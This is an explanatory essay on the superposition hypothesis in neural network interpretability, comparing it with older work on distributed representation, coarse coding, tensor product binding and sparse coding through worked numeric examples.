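# Superposition, tensor product representations and distributed coding: what is old and what is new

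## Neurons, directions and coloured shapes: the ideas needed

In research on artificial neural networks, *superposition* means that one layer of a network represents more things than it has dimensions. The word took on this meaning in 2022. The superposition hypothesis is the claim that trained networks, including the large language models behind chatbots, do this. Related ideas are older. In the 1980s Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues argued for distributed representation, in which many units together represent each item. Paul Smolensky's tensor product representation, from 1990, is a method for writing structured objects such as sentences as vectors. Bruno Olshausen and David Field's sparse coding, from 1996, describes each input as a combination of a few elements from a large set. Whether the 2022 idea repeats these or adds something depends on distinctions that everyday terms don't make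 clear, so this section defines the vocabulary first.

### Vectors, directions and readouts

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons, and each unit produces one number for a given input, its activation. The activations of one layer at one moment form a list, the *activation vector*. A layer of 100 units gives 100 numbers, which we can treat as a point in a 100-dimensional space. In a network where information flows only forwards, the later layers get all their information about the input from this one vector. Bau Lab's *Geometry of Distributed Representations* gives this as the reason for studying a single layer at a time.

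A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "red". A *direction* is a vector of length one in activation space that stands for a feature. Some of the best-known evidence for directions comes from word embeddings, the vectors that a network assigns to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which established the current meaning of "superposition", cites this result along with a dissenting paper. It calls a representation *linear* if every feature has its own direction and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. If **r** is the direction for red and **c** the direction for circle, then a strongly red, faintly circular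 thing might give the activation vector 0.9**r** + 0.3**c**.

We can read out a feature by taking the *dot product* of the activation vector and the feature's direction, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. A unit in the next layer takes the dot product of the activation vector and its incoming weights, so the next layer can use, in a single step, any feature that can be read with a dot product.

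Two directions are *orthogonal*, at right angles, if their dot product is zero, so reading one picks up nothing of the other. A space of 100 dimensions has room for only 100 mutually orthogonal directions, but it has room for many more that are nearly orthogonal. Suppose every entry of **r** and **c** is either 0.1 or −0.1, which gives each vector length one in 100 dimensions. If the two agree in 50 places and differ in 50, their dot product is exactly zero. If they agree in 55 and differ in 45, it is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, and the angle between them is about 84 degrees. Elhage and colleagues note that the number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit in a space can grow exponentially with its dimension.

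The relaxation introduces errors. When the input is red but not a circle, the activation vector is just **r**, and the readout for "circle" gives 0.1 instead of 0. This false signal is called *interference*, or crosstalk in older texts. No purely linear readout can remove it, but a *nonlinearity* often can. The usual one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Subtracting 0.2 from the readout and then applying the ReLU turns the false 0.1 into 0. A real circle reads 1.0 alone and 1.1 when red is also present, so it becomes 0.8 or 0.9.

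This works only while few features are active together. If ten other features are active, each overlapping with "circle" by 0.1, their effects can add up. If all the overlaps are positive, the readout is 1.0 even with no circle present, and no threshold can distinguish that from a real circle. If the signs are random, the overlaps mostly cancel, but they typically leave a remainder of around 0.3, positive or negative, and a positive 0.3 still passes the threshold. This is why it matters that features are *sparse*, meaning rarely active. Sparsity keeps the number of false signals low enough for the nonlinearity to remove the small ones.

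Researchers have not settled on a definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They used the third, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a more testable definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to explain networks by their internal workings. They define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour connected with that concept. The choice of definition matters because nobody can say that a layer holds more features than dimensions without first deciding what counts as a feature.

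### Transformers and polysemantic neurons

The networks discussed here are mostly *transformers*, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps an activation vector for each token position, called the *residual stream*, which starts as the token's embedding. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information between positions, and a block of neurons called the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both read the stream and add their output to it. Barez and colleagues write the stream at any layer as the original embedding plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs so far.

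*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) likens the stream to a wide radio band with room for millions of nearly interference-free channels. The comparison is helpful, but it assumes the superposition hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues do not yet consider established for large language models.

The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special role. Rotating the whole space and undoing the rotation wherever a component reads from it would not change the model's behaviour. In the MLP, however, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so it makes sense to ask what an individual neuron responds to. Some neurons respond to a single concept, such as "red" or "circle", mostly in networks that process images. Elhage and colleagues report that such neurons seem to be rare in language models. Many are *polysemantic*: the same neuron responds strongly to several concepts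 with no obvious connection. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that changing the neuron's activation must affect the behaviour associated with each concept.

The superposition hypothesis is meant to explain polysemantic neurons, but these can also occur without superposition. Take a layer of two neurons and two features, with red along (0.71, 0.71) and circle along (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron responds to both red and circle, so it is polysemantic. Yet the layer has as many dimensions as features, and the two directions are orthogonal, so the features don't interfere with each other. The neuron is polysemantic because the feature directions don't line up with individual neurons. Barez and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons for every feature.

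### Sixteen coloured shapes

Most of what follows uses one small example. Four colours (red, blue, green, yellow) and four shapes (circle, square, triangle, star) combine to make sixteen items. Olah (2023), who co-wrote the toy-models paper, uses coloured shapes like these in an informal note, *Distributed Representations*. He borrowed them from a 1989 paper by Thorpe, who compared four ways of coding them in neurons. One code is enough for now. It has eight units, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a red circle switches on the red unit and the circle unit. The eight units cover all sixteen items, and whatever the network learns about red things also applies to a red star, even if no red star appeared in training.

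A red circle shown with a blue square activates red, blue, circle and square, and so does a blue circle shown with a red square. The two scenes produce the same activation vector, so no later layer can tell them apart. This is the *binding problem*. It affects every pair of items that differ in both colour and shape. There are 72 such pairs but only 36 activation patterns to represent them, so each pattern stands for exactly two scenes. With three items, all different in colour and shape, each pattern stands for six.

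Extra dimensions can remove interference between features, but they don't help with binding, which means recording which colour goes with which shape. Even if the eight features have exactly orthogonal directions in a space of a thousand dimensions, red + circle + blue + square is the same vector as blue + circle + red + square, because the order of addition makes no difference.

Von der Malsburg, in *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*, traces the binding problem to Frank Rosenblatt, who in 1961 imagined a visual system with four neurons. One responds to a triangle anywhere, one to a square anywhere, one to any object in the upper half of the visual field and one to any object in the lower half. An output cell that responds to "square" together with "upper" will fire by mistake when a triangle is above and a square below. People make the same type of error when they see a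 scene too briefly. Researchers still dispute whether human vision has a binding problem in quite the sense once supposed. *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence* bases its argument on cases where people see the wrong combinations of colour and movement. The ambiguity in vectors is not disputed, because it follows from arithmetic.

There are two usual ways out, which O'Reilly and Busby, in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*, set side by side. The popular one, which von der Malsburg favoured, relies on timing: the units for red and circle fire together, and those for blue and square fire together at a slightly different moment. The alternative is to have units that respond to combinations. One unit per combination would do, but the number of combinations soon becomes enormous. O'Reilly and Busby argue that the cost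 is much lower than it looks, because one unit can serve several combinations. With three colours and three shapes there are eighteen scenes of the ambiguous kind, and a single extra unit separates each of them from its twin, provided that it fires for a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle. This unit is polysemantic, and it solves the problem precisely because it is. (With four colours and four shapes, one such unit is no longer enough.)

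Smolensky's answer was to join each item, or filler, to its role in the structure before adding anything up. Schemes of this family exist largely because of Rosenblatt's difficulty, and *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2021) presents the binding operation as a response to it.

### One word, two senses

Von der Malsburg called the mix-up of red circles and blue squares the "superposition catastrophe", but he used "superposition" in a different sense from Elhage and colleagues.

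In the older sense, to superpose vectors is to add them. *Tensor Products and Hyperdimensional Computing* (2023) formally defines the vector for a set of things as the sum of the vectors for its members. Below, *superposed storage* means holding several items in the same units by adding their vectors. *Superposition* alone means, as it has since 2022, that a layer linearly represents more features than it has dimensions.

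Superposed storage and superposition can each occur without the other. Suppose the eight colour and shape features lie on eight orthogonal directions in an eight-dimensional layer, and the input is a red circle. The activation vector is the sum **r** + **c**, so there is superposed storage, but there is no superposition because the features don't outnumber the dimensions. Suppose instead that each of the sixteen items has its own direction in a layer of ten units, and only one item is shown at a time. There is superposition because there are more features than dimensions, but no superposed storage because the layer never adds two items together. A transformer's residual stream has superposed storage by construction, because every component adds its output to the same vector. Whether the stream also holds more features than it has dimensions is an empirical question.

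Much of the argument about what is old and what is new comes from confusing the two senses of superposition. *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014) describes a recurrent network trained to hold several words at once in the same units. The network developed units dedicated to single letters and words, and more of them appeared when the task demanded more superposition. This is compatible with the 2022 findings, even though superposition in the 2022 sense is the reason dedicated units are missing. Elhage and colleagues also expect a network to represent things separately when it must represent many of them simultaneously, and to let their representations overlap when it meets them one at a time.

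Some older definitions were loose enough to cover both senses. In his thesis *Distributed Representation*, the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that the essence of distribution is "semantic superposition", in which several contents are represented over the same space. That description fits both a sum of two vectors and a layer that represents more features than it has dimensions.

Even in the 2022 sense, whether a layer has superposition can depend on what counts as a feature. The eight-unit code has no superposition if the features are the colours and shapes, because there are eight of them in eight dimensions. If the features are the sixteen items, the same activations represent sixteen features in eight dimensions. The directions for "red circle" and "red square" then have a dot product of 0.5, because they share the red unit, so they are not close to orthogonal. Olah treats representing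 an item through independent features (*composition*) and packing in more features than dimensions as separate strategies. He classes the eight-unit code as composition.

Whether the superposition hypothesis is a rediscovery is less contentious than one might expect, at least as a question of credit. Elhage and colleagues wrote that feature superposition "isn't a novel idea", and Olah claimed no novelty for his distinction and asked readers to send him earlier work. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) discuss distributed representation, polysemantic neurons and superposition in turn, as parts of one topic.

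If trained transformers store features the way the older schemes store items, then they share those schemes' known weaknesses, including the difficulty with binding, and decades of results on how many items a sum can hold before the readouts fail apply to them too. Elhage and colleagues have already borrowed one such limit, from the mathematics of recovering sparse signals. They do not address binding, and a footnote explains that they treat a red triangle beside a blue square simply as "blue", "red", "triangle" and "square" occurring together. If the old and new kinds of storage have only a word in common, the old results can suggest guesses, but researchers have to measure the networks afresh. Even if the storage is the same, a theorem about sums of vectors holds only for vectors that meet its conditions. Smolensky could choose his vectors to meet them, but training sets the directions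 in a transformer, and researchers have to find out what they are.

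## What "distributed representation" has meant

Researchers have defined *distributed representation* in several ways since the 1980s, and these definitions classify even the eight-unit code for coloured shapes differently. Olah distinguishes two ideas that the term covers, composition and superposition.

### Many units per item, many items per unit

The usual starting point is *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing*. It begins with the local code, which uses one unit per entity and is easy to understand because the network has the same structure as the knowledge it contains. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units represents each entity, and each unit helps represent many entities. A network that gave every word two units of its own would not qualify, because no unit would help represent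 more than one word. Hinton's *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* describes this as a many-to-many relation between concepts and neurons.

The definition applies to one group of units at a time. One group might handle images and another sentences, and the items within a group are alternative patterns over the same units, so a group normally holds one item at any moment. A transformer's residual stream is very different, since many components add their output to it at once. Most of the difficulties that Hinton and colleagues discuss arise when several items must be present together.

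Hinton and colleagues wanted patterns to overlap, because overlap lets a network generalise. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Learning changes the connections from every unit in the chimpanzee pattern, and since gorillas have a similar pattern, the network now predicts that gorillas like onions too. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans don't, corrections weaken the connections from the units that all the apes share, and the association with onions comes to depend on the units that set chimpanzees apart. Orthogonal patterns would keep the items from affecting each other, but Hinton and colleagues point out that this would also eliminate the generalisation. They call the same effect "interference" when the task is to remember unrelated items. Overlap is a large part of the reason for having a distributed code in the 1986 account, whereas in the superposition hypothesis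 it is a drawback of fitting in more features.

A second attraction was that distributed codes make it easier to add new concepts. For each one, a local code needs a spare unit that happens to have the right connections. With a million units, each connected at random to ten thousand others, the chance that at least one unit is connected to all six units in a particular set is about one in a million. A distributed code doesn't need a spare unit, because small changes to many connections can gradually create a new pattern of activity for the concept.

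### Coarse coding

The main technical result of the 1986 chapter concerns how to record a dot's position in a square using *n* binary units. Hinton and colleagues measure the accuracy *a* of a code by how many different patterns it produces as the dot moves a standard distance. Using half the units for horizontal position and half for vertical position is accurate, but it leads to the binding problem when there are two dots. A grid with one unit per cell solves this but needs many units. A thousand units make a grid of about 32 by 32 cells, so a dot crossing the square produces only about 32 patterns. The accuracy of a grid grows with the square root of *n* in a plane, and with the *k*th root of *n* in a space of *k* dimensions.

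*Coarse coding* replaces the cells with large overlapping circles, all of radius *r*, with their centres scattered at random. A unit is on when the dot lies inside its circle, so the pattern changes each time the dot crosses a circle's edge. A dot moving in a straight line crosses every circle whose centre lies within *r* of the line, once on the way in and once on the way out. The number of such circles is proportional to *n*. In a plane it is also proportional to *r*, because the nearby centres lie in a band of width 2*r*. The accuracy is therefore *a* ∝ *nr*. In *k* dimensions the band becomes a tube whose cross-section grows as *r*ᵏ⁻¹, which gives the general formula:

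*a* ∝ *n* · *r*ᵏ⁻¹

With a thousand circles in a square of side 1, a radius of 0.05 gives about 200 changes of pattern along a line across the square, and a radius of 0.1 gives about 400. Each unit is less specific with the larger circles, since the dot switches on about 31 units instead of 8, but the combination of active units locates the dot more precisely. The effect is stronger in higher dimensions. Specifying a short edge in three-dimensional space takes six numbers, so doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵, or 32. In one dimension, where *k* = 1, the radius drops out of the formula and coarse coding does not improve accuracy.

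The gain comes from using each unit more fully. A grid with one dot in it leaves nearly all its units idle. A unit that is on half the time conveys one bit, while a unit that is on one time in a thousand conveys about 0.011 bits.

Hinton and colleagues say that coarse coding works only when the features are relatively sparse, which here means that few dots are present. The superposition hypothesis places the same condition on its features. If there are so many dots that every circle contains at least one, every unit is on, and all such arrangements produce the same pattern. Letting each unit count the dots in its circle helps with a few close neighbours but not with many. Hinton and colleagues suggest making the circles about as wide as the distance between dots present at the same time. Wider circles locate a lone dot more exactly but separate neighbouring dots less well.

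Coarse coding is also useful only if the right response to a position is roughly the average of the right responses to its neighbours, which limits the comparison with superposition. The next layer adds up the effects of the active units, and nearby dots share most of their units, so nearby dots have similar effects. A thousand circles of radius 0.1 cut the square into tens of thousands of distinguishable patches, far more than there are units, but adjacent patches have almost identical activation vectors. Under the superposition hypothesis, feature directions are instead nearly orthogonal, so that each feature affects the others as little as possible.

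### An arbitrary mapping

The hardest test for an overlapping code is a mapping in which similar inputs have unrelated outputs. The spelling of a short word, for example, gives almost no clue to its meaning. Hinton and colleagues considered a middle layer between letters and meaning in which each unit responds to a set of words, though one unit per word seems more natural. Each unit sends input to every element of meaning, or *sememe*, that occurs in any word of its set, and a sememe switches on only if it gets input from every active unit. The correct word's sememes always do, and a wrong sememe sometimes does by chance.

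Let *p* be the proportion of words whose meaning includes a given sememe, *w* the number of words in each set, and *u* the number of middle units that one word activates. A set contains *w* − 1 words besides the correct one, and the chance that none of them has the wrong sememe is (1 − *p*)ʷ⁻¹. The sememe fails to switch on if this happens for even one of the active units, so the probability of a false positive is

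*f* = (1 − (1 − *p*)ʷ⁻¹)ᵘ

Suppose each sememe occurs in 1% of words (*p* = 0.01) and each word activates 100 units. If each unit serves 200 words, the layer needs only half as many units as there are words, and *f*, the chance that a given wrong sememe switches on, is about 5 in ten million. If each unit serves 400 words, the layer needs only a quarter as many units as words, but *f* rises to 0.16. If each unit serves 200 words but each sememe occurs in a tenth of all words, nearly every wrong sememe switches on. A unit can therefore serve many words as long as the sememes it helps signal are rare. This is close to the reasoning behind the superposition hypothesis, which also relies on a threshold to remove partial support.

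A small network of this type was also trained on 20 three-letter words with randomly drawn meanings. Its middle layer had 20 units, enough to give each word its own, but each unit helped represent many words. After long training, the network produced the correct meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing any one middle unit typically caused a few extra errors across several words, whereas a local code would have lost one word completely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, there were 140 errors, and in 83 of these the network produced exactly the meaning of a different word.

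The experimenters then added noise to all the middle layer's connections, which reduced performance from 99.3% to 64.3%, and retrained the network on only some of the words. It recovered quickly and also improved on the words they had left out. They regarded this "spontaneous" recovery as a signature of distributed representation, since a network with a separate unit for each word would not recover this way. The result comes from a single toy network, but it is one of the few tests of distribution in this literature based on a network's behaviour instead of a description of its units.

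### Distributed as "not local"

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, called a representation local if it assigns each item a single unit of its own, and distributed otherwise. This definition is simpler and broader than the 1986 one. The code with two private units per word counts as distributed, although no unit serves more than one word.

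His illustration was NETtalk, a network by Sejnowski and Rosenberg that learned to pronounce written English. Its input has seven pools of units, one for each of seven neighbouring letters. Each pool has one unit per letter of the alphabet, so the code for letters is local. The output units stand for phonetic features such as "front" and "nasal". Each speech sound is a pattern over these units, so the code is distributed for sounds, but it is local for features because each feature has its own unit. The eight-unit code for coloured shapes is likewise distributed for red circles and local for red. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* quotes a definition by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, in which no one unit is devoted to a given word, object or person. Whether a code meets this definition also depends on what one takes the items to be.

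Smolensky argued that whether the difference matters depends on how the network processes the vectors. If every unit's activity is exactly a weighted sum of its neighbours' activities, networks with local and distributed codes behave identically, subject to a few qualifications. For example, the two-neuron layer with red along (0.71, 0.71) and circle along (0.71, −0.71) becomes a local code if we choose new axes along red and circle. If we also convert the next layer's weights to these axes, every weighted sum stays the same. Olah mentions such rotated codes as a third, trivial sense of "distributed" and sets them aside because the rotation leaves the geometry unchanged.

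The equivalence has limits even in a linear network. Losing one neuron removes one feature from the local code but weakens both features in the rotated one. The usual learning procedures can also learn different things from the two codes. Nonlinear units break the equivalence. In the local code, a circle alone gives (0, 1), which a ReLU on each neuron leaves unchanged. In the rotated code, the circle gives (0.71, −0.71), which the ReLU turns into (0.71, 0). The readouts for red and circle are then both about 0.5, so they no longer identify the input as a circle.

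The equivalence also doesn't hold for codes that represent more items than they have units. No linear map can turn vectors in four dimensions into sixteen linearly independent ones, so a network that represents sixteen items in four units has no local equivalent of the same size. Smolensky noted that a local code with finitely many units can represent only finitely many items, whereas a distributed code can give an unlimited number of items their own patterns.

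### Distribution as shared storage

In his thesis, Van Gelder called "semantic superposition" the essence of distribution, and he surveyed the uses of the concept in a 1991 paper, *What is the 'D' in 'PDP'?* His criterion is superposed storage, meaning that a representation is distributed if the same resources represent several items, regardless of how many units each item takes up.

His later reference entry, *Distributed vs. local representation*, gives a network's connection weights as an example, since one set of weights normally represents many associations between inputs and outputs. By this standard, a network can store items in superposition in its weights but not in its activations. The twenty-word network holds one word at a time in its activations, but each of its weights helps to store many words. Its spontaneous recovery comes from the weights, because retraining on some words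 repairs connections that the others also use. The superposition hypothesis is mainly a claim about activations, so evidence of shared weights doesn't bear on it directly.

In his later entry, van Gelder raised the possibility that it is a mistake to define distribution by how items correspond to resources, and that its essence is some quite different property. Spratling (2005) argued in *Local versus distributed* that both "local" and "distributed" are open to misinterpretation and describe the coding strategies of neurons poorly. He was commenting on a long debate among psychologists about whether models of the mind should use local codes, in which the two sides had partly been using the same words for different things.

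### Thorpe's four codes

Thorpe's coloured shapes, as Olah retells them, make the disagreement easier to see. Thorpe named his four codes "local", "semi-local", "semi-distributed" and "highly distributed".

The local code has sixteen units, one for each combination of colour and shape. It can show a red circle and a blue square together without confusion, and a unit in the next layer can respond to any set of items. With the eight-unit code, a next-layer unit can respond only to some sets. Suppose it should respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles. The two wanted items give the same total input as the two unwanted ones, since each pair contains black, white, circle and triangle once. If both wanted items are above the threshold, at least one unwanted item must be too. Hinton and colleagues made the same point in 1986 with the words "wig" and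 "leg" and the non-words "weg" and "lig". No weights on individual letters can separate the words from the non-words, so they added units for the pairs "wi" and "le".

The local code also shows a danger of using *linear probes*, the simple classifiers that researchers often train to read some property from a network's activations. A probe would easily find "red" in the local code by adding up four units, but Olah doubts that such a code has a "red" feature in any useful sense.

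The highly distributed, or dense, code has four on/off units, which give 2⁴ = 16 patterns, one for each item. A single unit with the right weights and threshold can detect any one pattern. For the pattern 1010, weights of +1, −1, +1 and −1 give an input of 2, while every other pattern gives at most 1. Detecting sets of items is much harder. Sixteen items form 65,536 possible sets, and a single threshold unit can pick out only 1,882 of them. If the items get their patterns arbitrarily, the set of four red items will usually not be one of these, so the next layer cannot easily detect that an item is red.

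The semi-distributed code represents each colour as a pattern over one group of units and each shape as a pattern over another. In Olah's example, units A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square. Three colour units have three pairs, and switching on all three gives a fourth pattern, so six units are enough for the sixteen items. This saves only two units over the eight-unit code because the vocabulary is small. A hundred colours and a hundred shapes make 10,000 items. Fifteen units have 105 pairs, enough for the hundred colours.

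| Thorpe's name | What the code represents | Units for 16 items | Units for 10,000 items | Olah's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | each coloured shape | 16 | 10,000 | neither strategy |
| Semi-local | colours and shapes, one unit each | 8 | 200 | composition |
| Semi-distributed | colours and shapes, as patterns | 6 | 30 (two units per colour or shape) | both strategies |
| Highly distributed | each coloured shape | 4 | 14 | superposition |

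Olah argues that composition and superposition are separate dimensions, and that a code can use either, both or neither. He therefore considers it misleading to read the unit counts from top to bottom as a single scale from local to distributed. The dense code again uses whole items as its features, as the local code does, and differs from it only in packing them into fewer units.

### The counting argument

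Olah also thinks that the two strategies compete for the same resource. His argument uses on/off units. Hinton and colleagues had already remarked that, without such a restriction, a unit with unlimited precision could carry infinite information, so counting would be meaningless.

A layer of *m* on/off units has 2ᵐ patterns, which Olah writes as exp(*m*) because only the exponential growth matters. Suppose the layer represents *n* features, each of which can be present or absent independently of the others. The features have 2ⁿ combinations, and each combination needs its own pattern, so 2ⁿ can be no greater than 2ᵐ and the layer can represent at most *m* features, one per unit. If exactly one feature is present at a time, each feature needs only one pattern, so the layer can represent 2ᵐ of them. With ten units, the limit is 10 features in the first case and 1,024 in the second.

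The second option requires a nonlinearity to read out the features. A linear detector's output for the pattern 1010 must equal the sum of its outputs for 1000 and 0010. If a linear detector for 1010 gives zero for the other two patterns, as it should, it must also give zero for 1010. The detector described above works because it applies a threshold after the weighted sum.

Olah argues that two benefits people sometimes credit to distributed representation, generalising beyond the examples seen and representing more features than there are neurons, come from different strategies. In his account, generalisation comes from composition and the extra capacity comes from superposition, so a network can have more of one only by having less of the other.

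### When features are sparse

The limit of one feature per unit holds only if every combination of features can occur. A hundred colours and a hundred shapes make 200 features, which would have 2²⁰⁰ combinations if they combined freely. But each item has just one colour and one shape, so there are only 10,000 combinations, and 14 binary units have enough patterns for them. Seven of those units can represent colour and the other seven shape, because seven units have 128 patterns, so a code can be fully dense and still represent colour separately from shape.

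Olah makes the same qualification in general terms. If features seldom occur together, most combinations never arise, and the network can use the patterns those combinations would have produced to represent other features. He describes this as a simplified version of a result from compressed sensing, the study of when one can recover sparse vectors from few measurements. If the number of features active at once stays fixed, the number of features the network can represent can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

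If a layer of on/off units has to represent a thousand features and only one can be active at a time, 10 units have enough patterns for every case. If up to five can be active together, the minimum is 43 units, and for up to fifty it is 283. The layer needs a thousand units only when all combinations are possible. These figures are minimums for telling the combinations apart, and reading out each feature separately with a weighted sum and a threshold takes more units. Composition and superposition are "competing" in the sense that each additional feature that may be active at the same time requires more units, but a network with sparse features can still have a good deal of both.

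The semi-distributed code with 30 units also weakens the claim about generalisation. It generalises from one green thing to another just as the eight-unit code does, yet it has 200 features, so it has both of the benefits that Olah says trade off. But it becomes ambiguous when two colours are present at once. If units A and B code green and C and D code blue, the four active units could equally well mean the colours coded by A and C and by B and D. Coarse coding fails in the same way when dots are crowded.

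Sharing units also has a smaller drawback when only one colour is present. In a group of fifteen units, each colour shares a unit with 26 others, so half of what the network learns about green carries over to each of those 26. A threshold can block a carry-over of that size, but keeping it might be better. The carry-over is interference if the colours that share units are unrelated, but if green shares units with turquoise and lime, it is the kind of generalisation that Hinton and colleagues wanted for chimpanzees and gorillas.

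## Sparse coding: few active units from a large dictionary

Thorpe's codes for coloured shapes start from a ready-made list of colours and shapes. In the mid-1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field, then at Cornell University, instead used an algorithm to learn patterns from photographs. They looked for a set of patterns such that adding up a few of them would reproduce almost any small patch of a natural scene.

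Olshausen and Field were trying to explain the simple cells in V1, the first area of the cortex that processes vision. Each simple cell responds to edges or bars in a small region of the visual field, at a particular angle and within a limited range of widths. Earlier learning algorithms trained on photographs had not reproduced all three properties. Olshausen and Field proposed that we should expect all three in cells that form a sparse code for natural images.

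### The model

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, describe an image patch as a weighted sum:

*I*(*x*, *y*) = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ φᵢ(*x*, *y*)

Here *I* is the brightness at each pixel, each φᵢ is a fixed pattern the size of the patch, and the coefficient *a*ᵢ gives the strength of that pattern in this patch. Any difference between the patch and the sum counts as noise. The set of patterns is now usually called a *dictionary*, and the patterns are called its elements. Olshausen and Field call the sum a "linear superposition", in the older sense of addition.

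They choose the coefficients and the dictionary to make this cost as small as possible:

*E* = Σ [*I* − Σᵢ *a*ᵢφᵢ]² + λ Σᵢ *S*(*a*ᵢ/σᵢ)

The squared error, added up over the pixels, measures how badly the sum reproduces the patch. The function *S* is a penalty on activity, σᵢ is the typical size of coefficient *i*, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Olshausen and Field tried three penalties, |*x*|, log(1 + *x*²) and −exp(−*x*²), with similar results. For a given sum of squares, all three are lower when activity is concentrated in a few coefficients. With |*x*| and σ = 1, for example, coefficients of 1 and 0 have a total penalty of 1, while two coefficients of about 0.71 have a total penalty of about 1.41.

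A colleague, George Harpur, pointed out to them that minimising the cost function also gives the most probable coefficients for a patch, assuming that the noise is Gaussian and that coefficients are usually near zero and occasionally large. The penalty represents the second assumption.

The algorithm alternates between two steps. In *inference*, the dictionary stays fixed and the coefficients for one patch change until the cost stops falling:

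d*a*ᵢ/d*t* ∝ *b*ᵢ − Σⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ*a*ⱼ − (λ/σᵢ) *S*′(*a*ᵢ/σᵢ)

We can think of each coefficient as the activity of one unit in a network. Unit *i* receives the input *b*ᵢ, the dot product of the patch and element *i*. *C*ᵢⱼ is the dot product of elements *i* and *j*, so the sum subtracts the part of *b*ᵢ that the active units already account for. The last term pushes the activity towards zero. The overlap between elements, which causes interference in a simple readout, here determines how strongly their units inhibit each other.

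In *learning*, the coefficients stay fixed and each element changes by a small amount proportional to the average of the remaining error times *a*ᵢ. If an element is active when the sum is too dark at some pixel, the element becomes brighter at that pixel. The algorithm also adjusts the length of each element, because otherwise it could reduce the penalty simply by making the elements longer and the coefficients smaller.

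### What the algorithm learned from photographs

Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, trained a dictionary of 192 elements on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, nearly all the elements were short striped patterns, each confined to one part of the patch and with its own angle and scale. These patterns are close to Gabor functions and resemble those to which simple cells respond.

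Principal components analysis, which finds the orthogonal directions along which data vary most, had given patterns that spread over the whole image patch. It uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, so it can miss the structure of an edge, which involves at least three points in a line. Olshausen and Field demonstrated the limits of pairwise statistics with a picture of squiggly lines. A new picture with the same pairwise statistics contained no lines, while one that matched the statistics of 3 × 3 blocks of pixels did.

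The sparse code reproduced the patches with an error of 10% of the image variance. Before training on photographs, Olshausen and Field tested the algorithm on artificial images made from known elements, and it recovered those elements even when they were not orthogonal. This test matters for the later use of the method because nobody knows the correct elements for photographs.

The learned patterns matched biology well but not exactly. They were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for simple cells. The model also did not account for cells that prefer one direction of movement, or for the strongly nonlinear cells at later stages of vision. Other algorithms that imposed sparseness gave similar patterns at about the same time, so the evidence supports sparseness as a goal more than this particular network.

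### Why a larger dictionary makes the code nonlinear

A dictionary is *overcomplete* if it has more elements than the data have dimensions. Images contain many kinds of structure, and a larger dictionary can contain a close match for more of them, so each patch needs fewer elements. The first two published dictionaries had no more elements than pixels, with 192 elements for 256 pixels in one and 144 for 144 in the other. Olshausen and Field compared the number of elements with the "meaningful dimensions" of the input, which were fewer than the pixels because they had filtered out the finest detail.

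The size of the dictionary affects which types of element it contains. *Highly overcomplete sparse coding* (Olshausen, 2013) found new types, beyond the Gabor shape, as the number of elements approached ten times the number of dimensions. If the elements are supposed to be the features of natural images, those features depend partly on how many elements the researcher allowed. Elhage and colleagues' question of what counts as a feature therefore applies to natural images as well.

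With an overcomplete dictionary, there are many ways to write the same patch. Suppose a patch has only two pixels and the dictionary has three elements: φ₁ = (1, 0), φ₂ = (0, 1) and φ₃ = (0.71, 0.71). With the penalty |*x*| and a very small λ, the sum must reproduce the patch almost exactly, and the cheapest codes are these:

| Patch | Dot products with φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ | Sparse code |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0.71 | 1, 0, 0 |
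| (0, 1) | 0, 1, 0.71 | 0, 1, 0 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1, 0.5, 1.06 | 0.5, 0, 0.71 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 1, 1.41 | 0, 0, 1.41 |

The patch (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the encoding were linear, the code for (1, 1) would be the sum of their codes, (1, 1, 0). That code reproduces the patch, but its coefficients sum to 2, while φ₃ alone reproduces it with a coefficient of 1.41. Sparse coding selects the smaller sum, so the encoding is not linear.

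The first unit receives an input of 1 from each of the patches (1, 0), (1, 0.5) and (1, 1), but its activity is 1, 0.5 and 0 respectively. For (1, 1), the third unit has an activity of 1.41 and inhibits the first by 0.71 × 1.41 = 1, which cancels the input. A threshold on the first unit alone could not do this, because it would give the same activity for the same input. If the elements were orthogonal, the units would not inhibit each other, and the |*x*| penalty would only subtract a constant from each unit's input and set small values to zero. The threshold in the red-and-circle example removed interference in this way.

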